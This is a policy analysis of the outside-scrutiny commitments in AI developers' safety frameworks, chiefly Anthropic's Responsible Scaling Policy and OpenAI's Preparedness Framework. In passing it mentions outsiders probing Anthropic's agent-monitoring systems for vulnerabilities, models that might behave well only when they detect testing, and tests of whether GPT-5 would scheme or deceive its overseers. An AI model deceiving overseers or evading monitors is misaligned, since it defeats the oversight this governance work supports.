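# Outside scrutiny in AI developers' safety policies: what leading and second-tier companies promise

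## The four kinds of outside scrutiny and who promised them

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or an AI system that acts outside its developer's control. The idea dates from 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces it to METR itself, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, published the first company frameworks later in 2023.

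Most frameworks have what the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls an "if-then" structure. The developer names an ability that could enable extreme harm, such as PhD-level proficiency in biology (Meta's example), and tests new models for it. If a model has the ability, the developer holds back release or further training until safeguards reduce the risk to a level the developer accepts.

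At each of these steps the developer judges its own product. Its staff choose the tests, run them, decide whether a result crosses the line and write the public account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural conflict of interest, because the company that profits from an early launch also decides whether the launch is safe, and its safety team may come under pressure to narrow the tests or sign off too soon. Even in good faith, close-knit teams can talk themselves out of their doubts, and no company can foresee every way in which strangers will use its model. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that the people who carry out a framework know far more about whether the company follows it than customers, governments or rival developers do, and often more than the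 company's own board.

### Four ways to look inside

**Third-party testing** means that people outside the developer test a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. It can reveal faults unknown to the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities new to the company. Most outside testing goes less deep. Testers usually query a model through the same kind of interface that paying customers use, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies suggesting that tests limited to a model's outputs miss risks.

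**Sharing results with a government institute** means giving findings, or the model itself, to a state body that tests AI. The main ones are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Developers can share findings with an institute that would be dangerous to publish. If a model can supply a missing step in making a pathogen, for example, the public is safer if the details stay unpublished, but a government needs them to prepare for an outbreak. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold such details from their public documents. An institute that runs its own tests is also a third-party tester, and Brundage and colleagues credit the US and UK institutes with finding safety problems before release, which developers then fixed.

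**Public reporting** means publishing a model's capability and safeguard assessments, usually in a system card or model card that the developer releases alongside the model. Its advantage is that many different kinds of people can read it. A virologist whom the company would never have thought to invite may notice that the biology test was too easy, and a customer can compare two companies' cards. But the developer decides what to include. Brundage and colleagues write that published accounts rarely give the precise conditions of a test, and readers can't tell whether the company softened or left out a bad result.

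**A compliance review** is an outside party's check on whether a developer followed its own framework. If a framework requires new tests every six months and the company skips a round, testing the model won't reveal the omission, and the company may not mention it in the system card. A reviewer who can read internal records and interview staff has a fair chance of finding it. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an adequacy review, in which the outsider assesses whether following the framework fully would keep risk down. The distinction matters when comparing companies because a developer with an undemanding framework can easily pass a compliance review.

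### The Seoul commitments

One voluntary agreement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, includes all four kinds of scrutiny in some form. The British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, that sixteen companies had agreed to it. These included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere, as well as companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). Every signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, and the original sixteen agreed to do so by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025.

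The policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the commitments. In the preamble, the companies affirm their commitment to current best practices, including "internal and external red-teaming" (testing in which people try to make a model misbehave) and public reports on what models can and cannot do. Two numbered clauses deal directly with outsiders.

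Under clause VII, signatories will "provide public transparency" on how they carry out the commitments. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or reveal "sensitive commercial information", to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They "should still share" what they can't publish with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which is Canada for Cohere and the United States for the other eight companies compared here. Each company must decide for itself what to publish, what to share privately, and with whom. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses this problem for the period before training begins.

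Under clause VIII, signatories will explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the models' risks, judging whether the framework is adequate, and checking the company's "adherence to that framework", which amounts to a compliance review.

At the summit before Seoul, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give the UK institute that access. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul text in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that regulation would have to accompany it. California, New York and the EU have since begun to regulate.

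A definition at the end of the text limits "frontier AI" to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and every mention of a model refers to frontier models only. Read literally, the text places no obligations on a developer for its best model if that model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Brundage and colleagues use a broader definition, which includes any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the best.

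### Five questions for any promise

*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that people mostly discussed which companies had a safety plan and paid almost no attention to what the frameworks contained or whether companies followed them. Five questions help to examine the frameworks more closely. The table gives a loose and a firm answer to each, drawn largely from the options that Homewood and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues discuss.

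| Question | Loose answer | Firm answer |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the scrutiny? | The developer thinks a model warrants it | Every major release, or a fixed date |
| How firm is the verb? | "May", "as appropriate" | "Will", with no exceptions |
| Who chooses the outsider? | The developer, case by case | The developer, under published rules on independence, or someone else |
| What access does the outsider get? | Queries to the finished model | Internal systems, records and staff |
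| Who may publish what? | The developer decides | The outsider writes the report; the developer may remove only sensitive details |

The first two questions have to be considered together, because a company can write "will" and then add a condition that it alone decides has been met. Charnock and colleagues find that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contain hedges, such as "as appropriate" and "when available and feasible". Discretionary wording is therefore not limited to weaker developers, and a fair comparison has to look at how much each company leaves to its own discretion.

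A developer that can freely choose who scrutinizes it may look for someone lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement for this reason. They write that developers now grant deeper access under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

An outside reviewer with good access to a company may still be unable to publish its evidence, so access and publication need separate questions. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR had good access but, according to a summary by Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

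Clause VIII of the Seoul text, on external actors, commits companies to little. No event, such as a launch or an alarming test result, obliges a company to bring anyone in. Signatories firmly commit only to explain how outsiders are involved, and the words "if at all" allow a company to explain that it involves none and still keep its promise. The company chooses the outsiders, since governments, civil society, academics and the public appear only as examples. The clause promises nothing about access. The company also writes the explanation, and an outsider who disagrees with it gains no right to publish a different one. The preamble's commitment to external red-teaming appears stronger, but it also doesn't specify who does the testing, when, or with what access.

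Every company compared here signed this text, so they all share the same very low minimum. Any firmer promise in a company's framework is one the company added itself.

### Which developers lead

In this comparison, the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The second tier consists of other companies that have published a safety framework, mainly xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Cohere. The tiers are based on the strength of the companies' models, so a second-tier company could have a better policy than a leading one.

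The evidence for the line between leading and second-tier companies comes mainly from Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines nine tests into one index of model ability. In October 2026, the firm scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Models from those two companies held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50. No second-tier developer scored above 50.

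Google's place is less secure than those of the other two, and xAI and Meta have a real claim to be in the top group. In July, six developers had a model above 50 on an earlier version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). They included xAI (by then part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) and Meta, but not Google. In August, xAI's Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's best public model, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). Meta does better still in user votes. On Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers, its Muse Wonder ranked fourth in the week of 16 November, behind three Google models, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked seventh, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). IT之家 cautions that these votes reflect taste more than ability, and only eight points separated Muse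 Wonder from Claude Fable 5.2.

However, Axios quoted a fund manager who wouldn't say that either company had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic, and a Meta employee who said the company still felt behind. The October index also suggests that both are behind, so this report keeps them in the second tier, but their models are close enough to the top that neither company can use weak models as an excuse for a weak promise. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Cohere are more clearly second-tier, since none of them had a model above 50 in July.

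Model strength does not determine which companies make promises, either. The Chinese developer Moonshot came third in the July ranking but is not one of the twenty Seoul signatories.

There is a respectable argument for asking less of second-tier developers. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that some costs of an outside review are fixed whatever its scope, so a small company may struggle to pay for one. A weaker model may also add little to the danger that stronger models already pose. G42, a signatory from Abu Dhabi, applies this reasoning in its framework. If one of its models scores below another developer's model that evaluators have found to be clearly under a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its own is under the threshold too. That seems reasonable as long as the other model really is harmless.

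The argument gets weaker as the leaders' models become more dangerous. A developer one year behind has models roughly as capable as those for which the leaders were bringing in outside testers a year earlier, and it may have fewer people working on safeguards. Brundage and colleagues argue more broadly that when only some companies take part, the careful ones are at a disadvantage because they bear the burden of scrutiny, and the public is left exposed to the least careful ones.

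## Anthropic: external review of risk reports and a yearly compliance check

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and rewrote it completely as version 3.0 in February 2026. It has revised the text four times since then, and the latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes two main promises of outside scrutiny. Under certain conditions, outside reviewers will assess the company's Risk Reports, which it publishes periodically to explain the risks of its models and its reasons for continuing. About once a year, a third party will check whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

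The February rewrite made this scrutiny more important, because Anthropic now promises less about how much risk it will accept and outsiders depend more on seeing what the risk is. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

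### What goes into a Risk Report

Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, a Risk Report covers all of the company's public models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. It also covers unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally if the company has determined that they pose significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report. These risks are misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) and the automation of research. Any model that Anthropic runs for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically.

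Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a riskier internal model, it has 30 days from when it determines that the model is riskier, so a slow determination delays the deadline.

Each report must describe how a model might contribute to a catastrophe, each model's test results, and the safeguards in place and how well they work. Anthropic must then estimate the remaining risk from each threat, give an overall risk level, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, approve the report. If the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create most of the danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve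 it. The Trust is a body outside the company's management that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

Anthropic must also report noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed from the description in the previous report. The August 2026 report included a serious case. Filters meant to catch requests for help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict in the same report. It might easily have left this out of a system card written to accompany a new model.

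Anthropic may redact the public version to meet legal obligations or to protect intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy, and it states that this list is incomplete. The intellectual property exception is wide because it covers trade secrets and training methods, and evidence about how dangerous a model might become often also reveals how the company built it.

Since version 3.4, Anthropic has had to disclose that each redaction exists. It also aims to give a brief reason for each, but warns that many of these will be "very high-level". Readers may therefore have little idea how much the missing material matters. The contents page of an earlier Anthropic report lists an entire appendix as redacted, without a title.

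Anthropic's employees see more of its risk reports than the public does. At least 200 of them receive the full text, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Until July, everyone with regular clearance was supposed to get the full text. Anthropic narrowed the group because it wants fewer people to have the most sensitive information, especially as the company grows. The change weakens a safeguard for outsiders, because Anthropic counts on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much.

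### When an outside review is compulsory

Anthropic says it will "work toward a practice" of seeking comprehensive, public external review. It firmly commits to completing a review with at least one outside reviewer only when a Risk Report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

A model is **highly capable** if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. There are two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several parts:

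- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. The normal rate means both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

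Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years of normal progress in one year. Since progress compounds, the yearly growth factor is squared. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training is multiplied by 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it would be multiplied by 9 × 9 = 81. Making every researcher twice as productive might not be enough, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

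A report is **significantly redacted** if it leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, to the point that someone reading only the public version can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust decides whether a report meets this definition.

Suppose Anthropic concludes that an internal model could do the work of its whole research staff at three times their cost. Anthropic uses the model for autonomous research, so the next Risk Report has to cover it. In the report, Anthropic argues that the risk is low because of a new monitoring system, but the public version omits the tests of that system, so an outside researcher couldn't tell whether the argument is sound. Once one of the bodies listed above recognises this, Anthropic has to give an outside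 reviewer the full report.

Only the research threshold makes a model highly capable, so the policy wouldn't require a review of a model that gives real help to people trying to make a biological weapon but can't replace the research staff and hasn't doubled the pace of progress. This would be true even if Anthropic redacted most of the biology results for public safety and no outside reader could judge its conclusion. The gap is strange, because results that are too dangerous to publish are the ones a trusted reviewer should read in private. The other exemption, for a highly capable model whose public report has no important omissions, is easier to justify, since readers can assess the evidence for themselves.

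The narrower rule on external review presumably applies even where the policy appears to promise more. Anthropic's plans for models that cross the research threshold include Risk Reports "subject to external review", with no mention of redactions, but a footnote describes these plans as an overview of commitments made elsewhere in the policy.

Under the policy, only Anthropic's own estimate determines whether it must arrange a review, even when the result is close to the threshold. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, so it had no duty to arrange one. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed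 the threshold by 15 July, the report's coverage date. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

Anthropic changed its conclusion in November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported on 9 November that Ajeya Cotra of METR had written that the threshold looked crossed. The next day, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. But in the system card it had just published for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold.

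As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But the rule on external review depends on whether "a model" crosses the threshold, so it's unclear whether a company-wide finding based on future models would trigger it. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". The next Risk Report is due by February 2027. If Anthropic decides that the report covers a highly capable model, the redaction test will be the only remaining condition for external review.

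Anthropic can also change the threshold, and it reworded it in April and again in July 2026. Under the July wording, the threshold isn't crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI has made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic explained that it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that this has proved difficult to define. That is a fair reason to revise a definition, but it also means Anthropic can change the condition for its own review. The board must approve such changes and consult the Trust, but it doesn't need the Trust's consent.

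### Who reviews, and what they may publish

Anthropic says it will choose reviewers with significant experience of testing for dangerous capabilities, including how such tests can mislead. For example, a model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in its chain of command must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also must not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic.

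The policy also treats a team as unsuitable if its income, reputation and survival all depend "entirely" on repeat work for Anthropic and similar companies. The word "entirely" makes this test easy to pass. METR has reviewed more of Anthropic's reports than any other outside organisation named here. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts free access to models and credits for running them. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so offending an AI company probably wouldn't threaten its finances, but it still needs developers to give it access to do this kind of work.

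In rough outline, a full review would start with Anthropic's staff drafting the Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, along with any decisions about developing or releasing models, and then send it to the board and the Trust. Anthropic must give the outside reviewer the same report within a week of that. It asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, but there is no consequence if the reviewer needs longer.

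The reviewer therefore starts work after the executives have made their decision. A damning review could embarrass the company into changing that decision, but the policy doesn't require the company to wait for the review. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing external reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may require this later.

Anthropic may withhold parts of the report from reviewers only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and the policy rules out withholding material merely because it is sensitive or might leak. Anthropic can divide the report among several reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one of them. This makes sense if a virologist reads about biological weapons and a computer scientist reads about misalignment, but it could mean that nobody outside the company reads the whole argument. Beyond the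 report, Anthropic expects to "invest some time" in answering reviewers' questions, but it doesn't promise them interviews, internal records or the raw data behind a test.

In the written review, the outside reviewer assesses whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and states where they disagree. They also assess the redactions, including whether any hidden material matters to a disagreement. This helps the public because a reviewer who can't reveal a piece of evidence can still tell readers that it affects the conclusion.

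Reviewers may publish criticism of the report and of Anthropic's conduct during the review, but not confidential information such as a model's size, cost or architecture. Anthropic doesn't explain who settles disagreements about what is confidential.

Anthropic has kept more control than this over some voluntary reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication of the review, which they wrote for METR, or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions while the company reviewed their text. They expected future terms to differ because Anthropic had since begun giving a METR team employee-like access as embedded assessors.

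Anthropic did use its right to redact parts of the broader assessment that METR published in November. Even so, the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and disclose whether the redactions mattered. Zinner notes that the missing evidence included forecasts of how future models would perform. Anthropic's November finding that it had met the threshold depends on such expectations, so the public can't check it.

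Since version 3.2 of the policy took effect on 29 April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review of all or part of any Risk Report without waiting for Anthropic's executives. It can do so regardless of how capable the models are or how much is redacted. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers and must brief the Trust regularly. These powers could fill the biology gap described above, but a review the Trust requests may be private, in which case the public would learn nothing directly from it.

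Constantin and Mowshowitz both say in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report when it came out. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the Trust should at least request one next time.

### What the voluntary reviews found

METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. The first covered a pilot report on sabotage, the risk that a model would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. METR and an internal team at Anthropic both reviewed the draft. Anthropic says that both agreed with the overall level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence, and that the process led it to substantially revise its account of the threats. METR (2025) also judged the redactions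 justified on balance.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the material Anthropic supplied for the March review included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic supplied all of this voluntarily, and its policy does not promise reviewers the internal draft.

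The most critical review, METR (2026), appeared in May. It examined the February Risk Report's argument that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees about how they used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before it could automate research fully.

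METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that anyone had used it to automate a key field of research. Anthropic's failure to support its conclusion adequately did little harm with this model, but the right conclusion might be different for a more capable one, and equally weak evidence could fail to show that.

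The May review also shows what an outsider can add, since readers of a public report never see the survey responses and so can't detect a miscounted answer. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed, and published reviews of both the original and the revised text so that readers could compare them.

METR reviewed two parts of the August report in the autumn. Its October review, on misalignment, was fairly light and relied solely on the internal version of the report. For its November review, on automated research, METR also had extensive other data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, though it thought they might have crossed the threshold. By then those models were almost four months old. Such delays matter more if AI progress is now twice as fast as it was.

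### The yearly compliance check

Separately, Anthropic promises to commission a third party "on approximately an annual basis" to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer will consider only procedure, not "substantive outcomes". They could check that a Risk Report came out within six months, that the board received it, and that at least 200 employees could read the full text, but not whether the report was right about the risk.

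This promise is less detailed than the rules on external review. Its trigger is much firmer, though, because it applies every year, whatever the models can do. Anthropic doesn't specify who may carry out the check, what records they will see or whether anyone will publish the result. The policy's conflict-of-interest rules cover reviewers of Risk Reports but not this check.

There is no public sign that a third party has completed a compliance review. The promise was already in version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, so at least one review should have taken place by now. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy and related news, and as of 1 July 2026 it listed no third-party compliance review. According to Zinner, the latest dated entry on the policy page in mid-November was the August Risk Report. A reviewer may have finished the work privately, since Anthropic promised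 only to commission it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a review took place.

Anthropic has published one compliance check of its own, from October 2024. The company found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had changed a test of autonomy without updating the policy. Some of its tests also didn't use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic said none of this had created more than minimal risk.

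Anthropic was candid in publishing these lapses, most of which look minor. It responded to the late tests by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse, which may well be true. But the company found the breach, judged it harmless and relaxed the rule without any outside involvement. A published third-party review would at least have given readers a second opinion.

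### What version 3 dropped and added

Anthropic made several promises about outside input in version 2.2 that it later changed or removed.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | Summaries of capability and safeguard assessments when it deploys a model | Risk Reports every three to six months, and analyses of single models in some cases |
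| Outside experts | "Will" consult them when designing and running assessments; "may" do so before final decisions | Will "usually" seek their feedback on Risk Reports; includes outside tests "as appropriate" |
| External review of reports | No promise | Compulsory in narrow conditions, or if the Trust requests it |
| US government | Will notify it if a model needs more than the basic safeguards | No equivalent promise |
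| Possible breaches of the policy | Will periodically publish information on internal reports of them | "May" give public notice of a confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk |
| Compliance review | About once a year | About once a year |

The rewrite dropped the promise to notify the US government, and the policy's changelog doesn't mention the removal. The promise had already become less useful in practice because Anthropic now routinely applies stronger safeguards. Version 2.2 also included a statement that if Anthropic kept a model private, it would "likely" share test details with a government body instead. Risk Reports partly replace this by covering the riskiest internal models. Anthropic also has a testing agreement with the US government institute, CAISI, separate from the policy.

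The new wording on breaches is a clearer loss. Anthropic used to say it would publish information about possible breaches from time to time, but now it may choose not to, even after confirming a serious one. Risk Reports, however, are a substantial gain. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised the public only summaries and had no duty to explain whether the benefits of its models justified their risks.

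*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomed the added transparency but objected that the new reports "still largely rely on self-reporting". The objection is fair, because Anthropic's staff run most of the tests and write the report, and its executives approve it. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) even includes a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment, which covers Claude models.

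When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite in February, it said it wanted to increase the "transparency and accountability" of its decisions. To address its reliance on self-reporting, Anthropic says in the policy that it wants outside reviewers' judgements to carry significant weight with the public and with employees. It also says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review, so it is treating such review as an experiment. Anthropic also relies on the large number of employees who read the full reports. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public.

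The point about a lack of organisations was reasonable in February, but Anthropic's actions have since weakened it. METR has now completed five reviews, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two more evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. If suitable reviewers are available, it's hard to see why a review should be compulsory only when a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report is too heavily redacted to judge.

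GovAI was more sympathetic to the rewrite as a whole. It thought a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it won't follow. It expected the effect to depend on how Anthropic implemented the changes and how other developers reacted. It hoped other developers would start publishing Risk Reports too, but worried that some would use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything adequate in return.

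## OpenAI: published findings and optional outside assessment

OpenAI promises to publish safety findings when it releases a frontier model, but it decides case by case whether outsiders will test the model. It doesn't promise a compliance review, even one as loosely defined as Anthropic's. Outside groups have tested its models before release since GPT-4, which is more than OpenAI promises, but they need the company's approval to publish what they find.

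### Two frameworks for two purposes

OpenAI published the second version of the older document, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025. OpenAI uses it to track three kinds of ability, with two thresholds for each: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. In biology, for example, a model reaches the High threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could help an expert create a new threat comparable to the most dangerous pathogens. Models that reach High need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

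OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed on 28 May 2026. OpenAI wrote it to meet the baseline requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework is about harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, while the new framework includes single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks.

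When it published the newer document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including where the company's practices go beyond what the law requires, so that framework is the place to look for voluntary promises to outsiders.

### What the Preparedness Framework promises

| Kind of scrutiny | Trigger | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
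| Publishing test findings | A "major" deployment | "Will release" information, redacted where necessary |
| Third-party evaluation of capabilities | OpenAI decides that a model warrants deeper testing, and outside evaluation is "available and feasible" | "Will work with" third parties |
| Third-party stress tests of safeguards | OpenAI decides that a model warrants them, and high-quality testing is available | "Will work with" third parties |
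| Independent expert opinion on the evidence | An internal committee wants one | "May opt" to get one |
| Independent security audits | A model reaches the High threshold | "Will require" them regularly |

OpenAI's promise to publish its findings is the most useful to the public. OpenAI says it will describe the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked ability and its reasons for releasing the model. For models above the High threshold, it will also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarise this information to protect intellectual property or safety, among other reasons, and unlike Anthropic it doesn't promise to disclose each redaction.

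When it announced version 2, OpenAI said it would publish its findings "with each frontier model release". The technology site The Decoder took this to mean that OpenAI would publish the internal reports on capabilities and safeguards that inform its decisions. In the framework itself, OpenAI promises only "information about" the results, so it can choose what to publish from those reports.

OpenAI also doesn't say whether internal use of a model can count as a major deployment, though its framework requires tests of any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. Anthropic's Risk Reports explicitly cover its riskiest internal models.

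Third-party evaluation depends on a longer chain of decisions. OpenAI's staff first run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The committee can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive may include an evaluation by an outside organisation, such as a laboratory study of whether the model helps people do biology, but it may instead consist of other work, such as consulting experts.

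If the automated tests place a new model well below the High threshold in biology, the committee can stop there, without any outsider checking whether the tests were too easy or whether staff failed to get the model's best performance. An outside evaluation is most likely when OpenAI's own tests have raised a doubt, but outsiders are particularly useful for finding problems that those tests missed.

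The condition that outside testing be "available and feasible" is reasonable in itself, since few organisations can safely test whether a model helps with biological weapons. But OpenAI strongly influences what is feasible because it sets the release date. A study that needs six weeks isn't feasible if the company allows two.

OpenAI uses its firmest language for security audits, and says it will periodically summarise the findings for the public. The auditors check how well OpenAI protects its models and systems against attack. The public could learn from an excellent audit that a model would be hard to steal, but not whether the model could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI describes the appendix containing this promise as a set of illustrative examples, which makes the commitment a little less firm than the word "will" suggests.

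If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, on the grounds that the danger already exists. It must then publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and "share information to validate this claim". OpenAI doesn't say who would receive that information.

The framework contains no promise to give a government institute test results or access to a model, though OpenAI works with both CAISI and AISI. It also leaves the company to monitor its own compliance. Employees can report suspected violations, and OpenAI says it will investigate them and take corrective action, but it doesn't promise to tell anyone outside the company what it finds.

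An outside reviewer might find little to enforce in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised version 2 as clearer than its predecessor but objected that OpenAI generally hadn't specified how confident it must be that its safeguards work. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is about the framework's adequacy, but it also affects compliance, because a reviewer can't easily show that a company has broken a rule to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

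### How outsiders tested GPT-5

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is the fullest account of the company's programme before embedded assessment. It gives the example of GPT-5, for which outside groups examined how long the model could work by itself, whether it would scheme or deceive its overseers, whether its plans for laboratory work were feasible, and how well it could carry out cyberattacks.

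METR contributed its time-horizon test, which estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The evaluations also included SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. The security company Irregular published an assessment of GPT-5 as well.

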